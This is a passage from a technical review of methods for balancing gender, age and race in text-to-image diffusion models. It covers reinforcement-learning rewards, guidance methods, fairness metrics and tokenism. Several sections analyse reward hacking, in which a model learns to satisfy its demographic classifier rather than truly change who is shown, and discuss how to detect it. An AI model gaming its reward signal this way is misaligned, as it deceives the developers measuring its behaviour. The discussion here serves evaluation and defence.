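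Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suspected that this makes reinforcement learning less likely to raise a score without making the intended change. Their evidence concerns how appealing images are, not demographics. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods to raise its score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. ReFL, a method that uses ImageReward's gradient, raised the average score from 0.17 to 1.29, while their reinforcement learning method raised it to 0.85. But ReFL's images had excessive detail and fine-grained noise, and human raters ranked it fourth of the five methods and the reinforcement learning method first.

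Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Pinterest, also designed an early reinforcement-learning reward for a demographic mix. For each prompt, the model makes 16 images, and a classifier sorts the people in them into four skin-tone classes. The reward is the distance from equal shares, with a minus sign:

reward = −√( Σ (share of each class − 1/4)² )

The best possible reward is 0, with four images in each class, and the worst is −0.87, with all 16 in one class. Even a generator that picked each class with equal probability would average about −0.20, because chance makes most batches uneven. The training prompts came from 240 million Pinterest images of people. A captioning model described each image, and the team removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

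On portraits of 100 occupations, the distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453. If one skin tone dominated and the other three shared the rest equally, the dominant tone's share would have dropped from about 73% to 64%. On a second set of prompts, which described people with random objects, the distance fell from 0.576 to 0.498. These gains are modest, perhaps partly because all 16 images in a set share a single reward. If 15 people have light skin and one has dark skin, the picture of the dark-skinned person gets the same poor score as the others, so the model can learn only from differences between whole sets.

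The same study's result for RAFT, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring images, is more worrying. RAFT reached 0.464 on the occupations, almost level with reinforcement learning, but its images were over-saturated and less realistic. Skin tone is hard to measure from pixels because saturation, exposure and lighting all change the colour of a face without changing who is shown. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the stronger colours contributed to RAFT's score, and a developer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to suspect that they might have.

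### Fair-GRPO, from count to update

Later rewards give each image its own score. Fair-GRPO, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, is the count-based reward that the last section introduced. A small example shows the whole calculation. Suppose a group of eight images of a doctor contains seven men and one woman. (Chen and colleagues use groups of 20.)

1. **Count.** The classifier labels each image, giving counts of 7 and 1.
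2. **Take the log-ratio.** An image in a category with count n earns log((8 − n)/n). The woman earns log(7/1), or +1.95, and each man earns log(1/7), or −1.95.
3. **Centre.** The program subtracts the average reward over the categories. For two genders this average is already zero. For five racial categories it is not: in a perfectly balanced group of 20, with four images per category, every image would earn log(16/4), or +1.39, if the program skipped this step.
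4. **Clip.** Rewards below −5 become −5, and rewards above 5 become 5.
5. **Combine.** Each image's rewards for gender, age and race add up with equal weight.
6. **Standardise.** The program subtracts the average reward for this prompt and divides by the standard deviation, using running estimates of both. If those came from this group alone and gender were the only attribute, the woman would end up with +2.65 and each man with −0.38.
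7. **Update.** Training makes images with positive values more likely and images with negative values less likely. It limits the size of each step, and a penalty holds the model near the original.

Suppose the classifier mistakes one of the seven men for a woman, perhaps because his skin came out unusually smooth. The counts become 6 and 2, and his picture gets a reward of log(6/2), or +1.10, instead of −1.95. Training will then make pictures like his more common. This can happen in reinforcement learning even without the classifier's gradient, as long as the classifier occasionally makes this mistake by chance.

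When a racial category is missing, steps 3 and 4 can also combine to give every image the same reward. For example, 20 images might show 16 white, two Asian and two Black people, and nobody from the other two racial categories. If the small constant in the formula is one millionth, the value Chen and colleagues use in their fairness metric, each missing category adds 16.8 to the sum used to calculate the average. The average rises to about 7.3, and subtracting it pushes the values for all three groups present below −5. Clipping then gives every image −5, so the reward no longer favours the Asian and Black faces over the white ones. A larger constant would reduce this effect.

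### What the HoloFair metric measures

Chen and colleagues judge the result with a metric of their own, the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index. It starts from normalised entropy, which is 1 when all K groups have equal shares and 0 when every image shows the same group:

entropy = −Σ share × log(share) ÷ log K

The index is the square root of the product of two numbers. The first is the geometric mean of the entropies for gender, age and race on neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The second uses prompts with one of nine adjectives, such as "an aggressive person" or "a successful person". Each adjective gets its own geometric mean over the three attributes, and the second number is the 10th percentile of those nine scores, which is close to the lowest. A geometric mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a good mix in one place can't make up for a severe imbalance elsewhere.

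This design reveals imbalances that neutral prompts do not. SDXL scored 0.82 on neutral prompts, the best of eight generators, but only 0.29 on the adjective prompts.

Fair-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 neutral prompts and raised its index from 0.52 to 0.68. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the index rose from 0.66 to 0.79. On neutral prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had little gender skew to remove. Its gender entropy rose from 0.987 to 0.9999, equivalent to moving from about a 57–43 split to 51–49, and most of the gain on these prompts came from age and race.

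The adjectives had much further to go. Chen and colleagues report an entropy for each one, and converting these back into shares gives the following picture for gender:

| Adjective | Share of the rarer gender before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| Intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| Compassionate | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| Poor | 15% | 27% |
| Unprofessional | 21% | 24.5% |
| Gentle | 28% | 37% |
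| Trustworthy | 43% | 36.5% |
| Professional | 27% | 21% |
| Successful | 8% | 5.5% |

Gender balance improved for six adjectives and worsened for three. Age variety also fell for five of the nine, including "professional" and "successful", even though the reward covered age. Like the disparity score, entropy does not show which gender is rarer, so the rarer gender may have changed during training. If women made up 27% of the people shown for "professional" before training, they could make up 21% or 79% now.

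### The test for reward hacking

All of these figures depend on SpaFreq, the classifier that Chen and colleagues built. It analyses each picture both as an ordinary image and as a map of coarse shapes and fine edges. Its training set of about 120,000 images includes some 20,000 made by image generators. On 518 generated faces that people had labelled, it got gender right 97.9% of the time, age 95.4% and race 92.3%. Including generated images in the training set greatly improved its accuracy on gender, which was only 87.2% when it was trained on the photographs in the FairFace dataset alone.

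SpaFreq's accuracy is impressive, but the 518 faces came from generators that had never trained against it. A classifier can label almost every ordinary picture correctly and still mislabel pictures from a model that has been trained for thousands of updates to satisfy it. SpaFreq's sensitivity to fine texture may even add to the risk, since texture went wrong when Shen and colleagues trained the U-Net.

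Chen and colleagues checked for reward hacking by saving copies of the model during training, measuring each copy's fairness index on separate test prompts, and plotting the index against the training reward. Both rose steadily, and the index ended near 0.67. They conclude that the model avoided reward hacking and actually became fairer.

The plot can't support that conclusion, because both curves come from SpaFreq. If the model had learned to draw men whom SpaFreq classifies as women, the reward and the index would have risen together in the same way. The plot does rule out a narrower failure, in which the model memorises the training prompts and doesn't improve on new ones.

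The quality measures also leave open whether training changed who is shown. The generated images matched their prompts slightly better and were slightly more similar to real ones, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76. These results make severe damage to the images unlikely. But a convincing portrait of a male doctor matches the prompt "doctor" and resembles a real photograph whatever label SpaFreq gives it. When Chen and colleagues validated SpaFreq, they also ran the FairFace classifier on the same 518 faces, and it classified gender correctly 92% of the time. Running FairFace on the tuned model's images would have been a better test than the quality measures, because it classifies gender and had played no part in the reward.

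The main safeguard is the penalty in the last step of the update, which grows as the tuned model's noise predictions move away from those of a frozen copy of the original. Clipping the rewards and limiting each update also prevent sudden jumps. The ablation study switches the gender, age and race rewards on and off but keeps the penalty in place, so it does not measure how much protection the penalty provides.

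None of this is evidence that Fair-GRPO fooled its classifier. The people in the sample images that Chen and colleagues print are visibly more varied. It is still unclear how much of the measured gain a viewer would see.

### Ambiguous faces

A model can also satisfy the classifier with faces that mix features people associate with men and with women. Some people are androgynous, and a generator should be able to show them, but a binary classifier counts every face as either a man or a woman. A face with a probability of 0.51 for "woman" counts as much as one with 0.99. In the extreme case, a generator could draw much the same androgynous person every time. If the classifier labeled half of those images "man" and half "woman", the disparity score would be the same as for an even mix of men and women.

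Shen and colleagues noticed a mild version of this when they broadened their training. They added 250 sports, 150 freely worded prompts about occupations and 40 descriptions of people to the 1,000 occupations. The combined model reduced gender disparity in all four categories, for example from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports. They thought it was also more likely than a model trained on one category to produce faces that blend male and female characteristics, but they give no count or explanation.

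*LightFair* trains the text encoder until the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "doctor" is equally far from the average embedding of male doctors' pictures and that of female doctors' pictures. This could produce faces that look halfway between male and female, so the study generated 100 doctors with each model and counted the faces for which the classifier's probability of "male" fell between 0.45 and 0.55. There were six with the original Stable Diffusion and five after the correction. *LightFair* attributes this to the U-Net, which learned from its training data to generate one gender per face and which the method does not change.

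This result is somewhat reassuring, but five in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the test could easily have missed a doubling. It also covers only one occupation. The score band is narrow, and a face that scores 0.65 may look just as ambiguous to a viewer. Many classifiers also give confident scores even to unclear faces.

Chen and colleagues let their classifier abstain when its confidence is too low. That stops ambiguous faces from counting as men or women, but it also removes them from the results. If training produced more of such faces, the increase would appear only in the number of abstentions.

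### Second classifiers and human judges

The easiest protection is to train with one classifier and evaluate with another. Shen and colleagues did this, but it did not expose the problem with the U-Net, which scored 0.22 on a classifier not used in its training. Either the mismatched faces were too rare to affect the average, or both classifiers made the same mistakes. The latter is plausible because classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar cues. The evaluation classifier is therefore most useful when its training data and design differ from those of the training classifier. Even then, it helps more with gender than with race, on which the classifiers used by Onoda and colleagues often disagreed.

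*LightFair* independently retested Shen and colleagues' method with six occupations and a different prompt. The gender imbalance fell by about half, from 0.73 to 0.38, compared with about two-thirds in the original study. The change of prompt and occupations could explain the smaller reduction, so it is weak evidence of reward hacking, but it is a good reason to expect a method to perform less well than it did in its first evaluation.

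Finding out what people see in the images requires asking people. *LightFair* asked 30 participants to rate the fairness of images from several models on a scale of 1 to 5, and the ratings didn't follow the measured imbalance. Shen and colleagues' method had a lower measured gender imbalance (0.38) than two other fairness methods, BalancingAct (0.41) and FairMapping (0.46). It also had the lowest measured racial imbalance of the three. But the participants rated it lowest for fairness, at 3.2, compared with 3.5 for BalancingAct and 3.8 for FairMapping. *LightFair*'s own method came first with both the classifier and the participants.

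This reversal is weak evidence. The differences in gender imbalance are about as large as their margins of error, and the participants agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated a general impression of fairness, which image quality could have influenced. Showing them one face at a time and asking what gender they saw would have been simpler and more informative.

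Zhang and colleagues asked a more concrete question about skin tone. Raters saw two sets of six portraits, one from each model, and chose the set with more diverse skin tones. This tests whether the change is visible, but it can't establish how close a model has come to equal shares.

A small check can be useful. If viewers would disagree with the classifier about one face in ten, a random sample of 30 faces has a 96% chance of including at least one such face. The faces most worth checking are those where the original model generated a man and the tuned model, starting from the same noise, generated someone the classifier labels a woman. Shen and colleagues already generate such pairs for their similarity scores.

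### Penalties for drifting from the original

The other remedies act during training. Besides rewarding skin-tone diversity, Zhang and colleagues keep training the model on its original task, removing noise from real captioned images. When they left this out, the portraits became grainy and less realistic. They also tried training on several rewards at once, so that images had to score well on more than skin tone. With the skin-tone reward alone, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.567 to 0.479, but the ImageReward score dropped from 0.27 to 0.09. A model trained jointly for skin tone, human preference and correct combinations of objects gave up little diversity, with a distance of 0.499, and its ImageReward score was 0.70.

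Penalties like these work well against damage that spreads across the whole picture, such as grain or garish colours. They are less suited to cases where the classifier mistakes a man for a woman. A penalty on distance from the original favours the smallest change that earns the reward, and altering a man's skin texture is a smaller change than drawing a woman. Too strong a penalty could therefore make the model more likely to alter the texture instead. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by putting a lower weight on preserving faces that need to change. Their face-realism loss discourages strange textures, but a realistic picture of a man also satisfies it.

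*GARDO* (2025), a general method for reinforcement learning on diffusion models, penalises only the images whose rewards look unreliable and leaves the others free to change. It also updates the reference model periodically, so that the penalty doesn't tie the generator to its starting point forever, and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest. The paper targets reward hacking in general and doesn't test demographic balance, but the selective penalty suits the problem. If two different classifiers disagreed about a face, training could treat its reward as unreliable and keep that image near the original, while a face that both classified as a woman would remain free to change.

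## How do guidance methods change who appears, and why can they reverse a stereotype?

Guidance leaves a model's weights alone and changes the noise prediction while each image forms, so a developer can add it to a finished model and adjust it or switch it off at any time. Fairness methods of this kind add a term to classifier-free guidance. With u for the backbone's prediction without the prompt, p for its prediction with the prompt and s for the guidance scale, the sum becomes:

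guided prediction = u + s × (p − u) + fairness term

The extra term usually comes from the same backbone. Subtracting the backbone's prediction for "male person" from its prediction for "female person" gives a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction at every step makes the person in the image look more like a woman, and subtracting it makes them look more like a man.

Guidance steers one image at a time, so the mix across many images depends on how the method chooses a direction for each. It can pick the direction at random, choose it based on the mix of people generated so far, or push every image away from the group the model usually shows.

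### A coin toss for each image

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, introduced a method called Fair Diffusion that draws the direction at random. When a prompt contains an occupation from a lookup table, the program tosses a coin. On heads it steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", and on tails it does the opposite. For a 70/30 target, the developer weights the coin. The draw takes no account of the person the model would have shown unaided, so a doctor who would have been a woman anyway may be steered towards looking like a man. (A later version also considers whether the prompt's context calls for steering at all.)

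Steering does not always work. Suppose it succeeds with probability r whenever the person has to change, and has no effect on a person who already fits the draw. Then

final share of women = r × target + (1 − r) × original share

If women appear in 10% of the original images, the target is 50% and r = 0.8, women appear in 42% of the steered images. Weak steering leaves the share between its original value and the target, and stronger steering brings it closer to the target without passing it.

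Steering can overshoot only if it works better in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model shows 10% of doctors as women by default, and half the images are steered toward women and half toward men. In the extreme case, every attempt to show a woman succeeds and every attempt to show a man fails. All of the first half would then be women, along with 10% of the second half, for a total of 55%. The risk is greater for a prompt that was already nearly balanced, since 40% women would become 70%.

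Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations and 250 images of each. They counted any share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. All six of their example occupations fell within that range, as did the median for occupations that had leaned female and the median for those that had leaned male. Some occupations still fell outside it, but nearly one in five would do so by chance even if every image had exactly a 50% chance of showing a woman. "Dishwasher" failed because the model often drew the machine instead of a person.

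The wording of the instruction mattered too. Friedrich and colleagues tried several alternatives to "female person" and "male person", and all worked less well. They also found that instructions for non-binary people gave fragile results.

### Steering by the mix so far

A coin toss has no memory. In a batch of 20 images, a fair coin gives a split of 13–7 or worse about a quarter of the time, and steering errors add to the variation. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, replace the coin with a record of past images. Their noise prediction is

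prediction = g × p + (1 − g) × I × (f − m)

Here f and m are the predictions for a female and a male version of the prompt, g is between 0 and 1, and I is +1 or −1. If most of the programmers generated so far are men, the program sets I to +1 and steers the next one towards looking like a woman.

Steering towards whichever gender is behind also compensates for steering that often fails. In the earlier example, with 10% women originally and a success rate of 0.8, steering towards women produces a woman 82% of the time, and steering towards men produces one 2% of the time. Choosing the direction by a fair coin therefore gives only 42% women. A program that always favours the gender that is behind will end up steering about 60% of the images towards women, so that about half the images show women. However, the program needs an accurate record of who appeared. If a classifier mislabels some of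 the men as women, the program will stop favouring women too early.

FairGen has to keep a separate record for each kind of prompt. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with clusters of earlier prompts. If the prompt is close enough to a cluster, FairGen uses that cluster's record. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster, unless the memory is full. If the threshold for a match were loose enough to group nurses with doctors, their opposite skews could cancel out in the record.

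Kang and colleagues also changed how the direction is calculated. Fair Diffusion uses the same two phrases for every prompt, which they found unreliable for long or complicated prompts. In FairGen, a language model writes both versions of the prompt, such as "A female computer programmer works hard in office" and its male counterpart. They trained the language model on such pairs, and then again on which pairs gave the best combination of balance and image quality. They report that FairGen reduced gender bias by 68.5% on Stable Diffusion 2.

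FairGen corrects the mix from one image to the next. Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, correct it within a batch, while all the images are still forming. A small predictor reads the signals at the narrowest layer of the U-Net and estimates the gender of each person taking shape. The program averages these estimates over the batch, compares the average with the target and adjusts the signals:

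new signals = signals − strength × gradient of the distance from the target

The gradient is zero when the predicted mix matches the target and changes sign when the mix passes it. It therefore pushes a batch with too many women towards men. Shen and colleagues' loss protects against overshooting in this way during training.

The batch method also doesn't specify which people change. Parihar and colleagues first tried assigning each image a gender in advance, but this often distorted the faces. To find out why, they sorted images of women by their distance from a classifier's dividing line between the genders, then steered them all towards men. The half nearest the line changed cleanly, while the half farther away came out distorted.

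Steering the whole batch mostly changes the images whose gender the predictor is least sure of. The predictor is a linear layer followed by a softmax, so with two genders the push on each image is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the estimated probability of "woman". This product is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.05 when q is 0.95, so the undecided face gets about five times the push.

Because the program averages probabilities instead of counting people, a batch in which every face scored 0.5 would also meet the target exactly. In practice, the correction can fall well short of the target. A gender imbalance of 0.41 remained in *LightFair*'s retest, which most likely means the original majority was still the majority.

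A reading taken halfway through is also uncertain, since the image is still partly noise. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, avoid this problem by finishing the batch before they correct it. Their program generates the images, has a classifier estimate the mix, and works backwards through all the denoising steps to find small changes that would bring the mix closer to the target. It then generates the batch again from the same noise with those changes, and repeats. The program minimises

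cost = distance from the target + (ρ/2) × total size of the changes

where ρ sets the price of interfering. Going past the target raises both parts of the cost, so the method has no incentive to overshoot.

Luan and colleagues compared this with a guidance method that has the same target but relies on estimates, made partway through generation, of the finished images. The table gives the proportion of faces that would have to change groups to match the target.

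| Target | No steering | Guidance from partial images | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of three age groups | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Equal shares of two genders | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| Equal shares of four racial groups | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| 20% women, 80% men | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Young, middle-aged and old people at 2:3:4 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.013 |

Guidance based on partially denoised images made the final demographic mix worse than no guidance, even though the target was correct. This feedback helps only if the demographic estimates from those images are accurate.

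The new method's results are impressive, but they come from generators that make faces without a prompt, so we can't tell from them how well it would balance images for "a photo of a doctor". The method also needs extra computing and a fairly large batch, which makes it awkward for someone who wants a single picture. One of the study's other fairness measures uses the same classifier that steered the images, so it can't rule out that the steering produced some faces the classifier mislabels.

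### Pushing every image away from one group

DeCoDi, the method that Kupssinskü and colleagues applied to SDXL, is simpler. It has no coin and no record, only a list of words for the sampler to steer every image away from. Write b for the backbone's prediction when it receives that list as a prompt:

prediction = u + s × (p − u − γ)

γ = k × (b − u) + m × v

The number k sets the strength of the push, v is a running average of earlier values of γ, and m sets how much of that average to add.

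These formulas use only the image in progress, the prompt and the list of words. Neither includes a target, a count of earlier images or an estimate of who the image will show. They apply the same rule to the 200th image of a nurse as to the first, even if the previous 199 all showed men. The resulting share of women could be any value, depending on how many faces change at the chosen strength.

The push is also stronger than k alone would make it. The running average keeps 70% of its old value at each step, and m is 0.5. If b − u stayed constant, γ would gradually rise to twice k × (b − u). The guidance scale, 7.5 in these experiments, then multiplies γ along with the rest of the bracket, so a developer who raises the scale to make images follow the prompt more closely also strengthens the push. Kupssinskü and colleagues do not include k in their list of settings.

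They generated 200 images for each occupation with the original model and 200 with DeCoDi. Two annotators each labelled every image, one at a time and in random order, without knowing which model had made it. The percentages below pool their labels, 400 for each set of images. A positive gap means the group had more than an equal share.

| Images and group | Share before | Share after | Gap from equal share | Disparity score |
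|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, women | 99.5% | 13% | +49.5 → −37 points | 0.99 → 0.74 |
| Firefighters, white people | 88.5% | 11.25% | +63.5 → −13.75 points | 0.46 → 0.28 |
| Chief executives, elderly people | 55.75% | 0.5% | +22.4 → −32.8 points | 0.36 → 0.58 |

In every row, the group went from above its equal share to below it. Chance can't explain the nurse result, because if DeCoDi were equally likely to generate men and women, 13% women in 200 images would be more than ten standard deviations below the expected share.

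Kupssinskü and colleagues nonetheless present DeCoDi as a success, partly because they wanted the model to show both male and female nurses, and only 2 of the 400 labels were male before the change. Clothing, poses and backgrounds also stayed much the same. An automatic fairness score improved for nurses and firefighters with little loss of image quality, and the method needed no training. For chief executives, they concede that the images were as biased as before, but towards a different age group. They mostly judge success by how far the original bias fell, though, so a complete reversal also counts as a success.

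### How the word list shaped the result

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the lists. The one for chief executives contains "old", "wrinkles" and "gray hair", but also "middle-aged". The annotators could choose between young, middle-aged and elderly, so the sampler was steering away from two of the three options. This helps explain why 87.5% of the new executives were young.

The list of terms to avoid for nurses includes "young female". The share of young nurses fell from 71.75% to 9.75%, while the elderly share rose from 2% to 33.5%. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that gender and age are entangled inside the model. They may be right, but steering the sampler away from young women could by itself have made the nurses older.

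For firefighters, the list describes only white people, so it pushes the model away from one of the four groups without specifying how to balance the other three. Nearly all the people who replaced white firefighters were Black or Indian, and Asian people still made up less than 1%.

Two of the three results could have been roughly balanced if DeCoDi had steered fewer images. By the annotators' figures, applying the same steering to a random 57% of the nurse images would have produced an even split. Steering 37% of the executive images would have given about 33% young, 32% middle-aged and 35% elderly people. No such fraction would have worked for the firefighters, because even steering all of the images produced almost no Asian people.

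To choose these fractions, a developer has to measure the demographic mix for each prompt with and without guidance. This approach makes DeCoDi similar to Fair Diffusion with a weighted random choice.

### What the disparity score leaves out

The disparity score has no sign, so a weak correction that left women as 87% of the nurses would have scored 0.74, the same as DeCoDi's reversal.

For the executives, the score does rise, which reveals a problem. But the starting figure of 0.36 is unreliable, because the annotators often disagreed about the original executives' ages. Pooling labels from people who disagree can make a mix look more even than they individually judged it to be on average, but never less even. The original images may therefore have been more lopsided than 0.36 suggests, which would fit Kupssinskü and colleagues' finding that the imbalance hardly changed. The result after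 steering is more reliable, since the annotators then agreed on 83% of the images. Steering had the opposite effect on agreement about the firefighters' race, which fell from 96% to 74%, perhaps because the new faces mixed features of different groups.

A study should therefore report each group's actual share for each prompt next to the target. The line "Women: 99.5% before, 13% after, target 50%" makes the reversal obvious.

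Averaging the signed gaps over many prompts would cancel out opposite skews. When Friedrich and colleagues pooled all their occupations, the average share of women was within their fair band even for unsteered Stable Diffusion, so they reported the female-leaning and male-leaning sets separately. Even a median for each set can hide a few occupations that went far past the target, so the individual shares are still worth publishing.

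### Strength and starting step

Stronger steering affects the three designs differently. If steering is strong enough that every push succeeds, a coin toss keeps the share of women at the target, while a push away from women drives the share past the target to zero. Some intermediate strength of that push gives exactly half, but it depends on the prompt. A setting that balances nurses might barely affect librarians, or turn nearly all of them into men, if their original share of women or their resistance to steering is different.

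When guidance uses feedback, its strength determines how fast the mix moves towards the target. A moderate push can correct a batch gradually, but a very strong one might take the batch from 30% women to 70% in a single step, and the next step would have to push it back. The method has a limited number of steps to settle, and faces become harder to change as they form.

The starting step matters too, because the image is mostly noise early in sampling and a small push can change who appears, along with the pose and the background. DeCoDi waits until the seventh step so that the general layout can form first. At the same strength, starting earlier would probably turn more nurses into men and worsen the overshoot, while starting later would change fewer people and preserve more of the original picture.

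Choosing when to steer is harder in Balancing Act, because its predictor also needs a recognisable person in the image. Parihar and colleagues found that classifiers do badly in the early, noisy steps, and that some facial features have already formed by the time classifiers become useful. A face that already looks clearly female is then difficult to turn into a convincing male one. Steering the batch as a whole reduces this problem by leaving such faces mostly unchanged. Luan and colleagues avoid it by assessing finished images, but this requires generating the batch several times.

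### When removing gender from the prompt favours men

DebiasVL works on the text encoder's output instead of the noise prediction, but it also corrects without counting. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", and finds the directions along which their embeddings differ. It then shrinks those directions in the embedding of every prompt. In the simplest case, where all the pairs differ by the same vector d, it divides the part of the embedding that lies along d by

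1 + λ × (length of d)²

where λ is the strength. A very large λ removes that part altogether.

Shen and colleagues found that trying to remove gender from the prompt often made the gender split in the images more uneven, although one might expect it to become even. In addition to the rise from 0.67 to 0.98 already described, they report tests with two versions of Stable Diffusion, two prompt wordings and two sets of occupations for learning the gender directions. The long wording is "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", and the short one is "A photo of a [occupation]." The table gives the average gender disparity.

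| Generator and prompt | No correction | Learned from debiasVL's original occupations | Learned from 1,000 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, short | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, long | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, short | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, long | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Disparity rose in four of the eight combinations and fell in the other four. Learning from more occupations helped in one case, hurt in another and made almost no difference in the rest. A developer could not have predicted the result from the method's formula.

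The score of 0.98 does not show which gender dominated. The model might have exaggerated the stereotypes by drawing only male doctors and female nurses, reversed them by drawing only female doctors and male nurses, or drawn only men in every occupation.

In the failures that Wang and Specia (2024) examined in *MoESD*, debiasVL produced only male faces. When they increased λ while generating images from the same noise, male features became more prominent until, in some cases, the person's gender switched.

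They explain that the corrected embedding should lie midway between the male and female versions of the prompt but ends up somewhere else. A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose that along the gender direction "female nurse" sits at 3, "male nurse" at 1 and plain "nurse" at 2.8. DebiasVL shrinks the value towards 0, so increasing λ moves "nurse" past the midpoint of 2 and then past "male nurse". "Plumber", starting at 1.2, also moves further in the male direction. Zero is only the origin of the coordinates and need not be gender-neutral for the model.

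If that is what happened in Shen and colleagues' tests, debiasVL made the skew stronger in occupations that already showed mostly men and reversed it only in those that had shown mostly women. The general pattern would be a shift towards men, and the 0.98 alone is not enough to call it a stereotype reversal.

Strength seems to matter here too. Shen and colleagues used λ = 500 to get the result of 0.98. Wang and Specia used λ = 0.05 on the same version of Stable Diffusion, with different occupations and a slightly different prompt, and the average distance from an even split fell only from 0.281 to 0.279. *SANER* (2024) likewise found that a projection method of this kind lowered its gender-bias score only from 0.51 to 0.47, and that the prompt "A photo of a designer" still produced mostly men.

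Wang and Specia kept the projection but used it only to guess which way a prompt leans. Their system has two small add-ons to the U-Net, one trained on images of women and one on images of men. If the prompt seems to lean male, the system gives the female add-on a weight of 50%, the male one 10% and the original model 40%. The two add-ons' weights swap if the prompt seems to lean female. Unlike DeCoDi's, the push can go either way, but its size is fixed and it doesn't depend on the resulting images.

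The guess was right for 79% of occupations. It was wrong for others, including doctors, lawyers and firefighters, and for those the system favours the add-on for the gender that the model already shows too often. Wang and Specia chose cautious weights for this reason. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance from an even split still fell by about half, from 0.281 to 0.135. With 100 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.04 by chance, so many occupations were still far from an even split. Like the disparity score, this measure has no sign, so some of those occupations may have switched to a majority of the other gender without the average showing it.

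## Can a balanced total hide tokenism or unbalance other attributes?

A generator can show equal numbers of men and women for every prompt and still depict the women as tokens. The share of women doesn't measure their age or race, what they are doing, or which features make them recognisable as women. Training that corrects one share can also change other shares that the developer did not measure.

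### What tokenism means

Zimmer's review of the term, *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (1988), describes two older uses. The first referred to schools and businesses in the American South that sometimes admitted a few Black people, hoping to satisfy federal desegregation orders. They admitted fewer than were qualified, so the small number resulted from discrimination. Other writers used "token women" for women whom employers in male trades hired mainly because they were women, perhaps without the right qualifications.

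The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter turned the idea into a theory about proportions in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), which distinguished four types of group by their mix of people. In a "skewed" group, one type of person greatly outnumbers another, and the few are the tokens. Her evidence came from observing and interviewing a sales team that had recently started to include women, according to *Tokenism*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations. One effect she described is assimilation, in which colleagues see a token through existing generalisations about her group and expect her to fill a matching role.

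Tokenism in images could mean including a single minority member in a picture of a group, showing women in an operating theatre only as assistants, or marking a group with a stereotyped feature, such as a wheelchair for every disabled person. Researchers have measured stereotyped features in existing generators. They have also counted who appears for each occupation, but not who leads and who assists within a picture. The concern about a lone minority figure still rests mostly on argument, because the main test using pictures of several people pools all the faces rather than checking each picture separately.

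### Pictures of several people

Shen and colleagues tuned a model on prompts for one person, then asked it for pictures of two or three people in the same occupation. They scored the largest face in each picture, and then all the faces together.

| People requested | Faces counted | Gender disparity, before and after | Race disparity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Largest | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.14 |
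| Two | All | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.15 |
| Three | Largest | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.16 |
| Three | All | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.44 → 0.19 |

After tuning, the largest faces in the three-person pictures averaged about a 63–37 gender split, compared with 58–42 for all the faces. Chance explains some of that difference, since the first figure is based on a third as many faces. The rest may be because one gender appears in the foreground disproportionately often.

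Neither count shows how people are combined within each picture. In a set of 100 pictures of a ten-person board, for example, half might show nine men and one woman, and the other half nine women and one man. Men and women would each make up half of the 1,000 faces, so the disparity score would be zero, yet every picture would be skewed, with one token member. If a coin toss decided each person's gender, only about 2% of the pictures would have a 9–1 split. To detect token figures, a study has to report how often each combination of people occurs within a picture.

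### Young women and old men

Pictures of one person can hide a similar problem. Here are 100 images of a doctor, with equal targets for gender and age:

| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The gender and age disparities are both zero, but there are no old women or young men. Scoring the four combinations of gender and age as separate groups reveals this imbalance. The groups' shares differ by 0.5 in four of the six pairs and are equal in the other two, so the joint disparity is 4 × 0.5 ÷ 6, or 0.33, out of a maximum of 0.5.

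The two totals leave one number free. If a is the share of young women, then

young women = old men = a

old women = young men = 1/2 − a

and a can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Separate losses for gender and age are equally satisfied with every value of a, and only a = 1/4 gives an even mix.

Shen and colleagues anticipated this when they added their 75/25 age target, in which "old" means about 40 and over, to equal targets for gender and race. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race:

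share of old people, given gender and race = 0.25, for all eight combinations

A quarter of each group, such as Asian women or Black men, should then be old. Since the eight groups should also have equal shares, each of the 16 combinations has a fixed target share, 9.4% for each young group and 3.1% for each old one.

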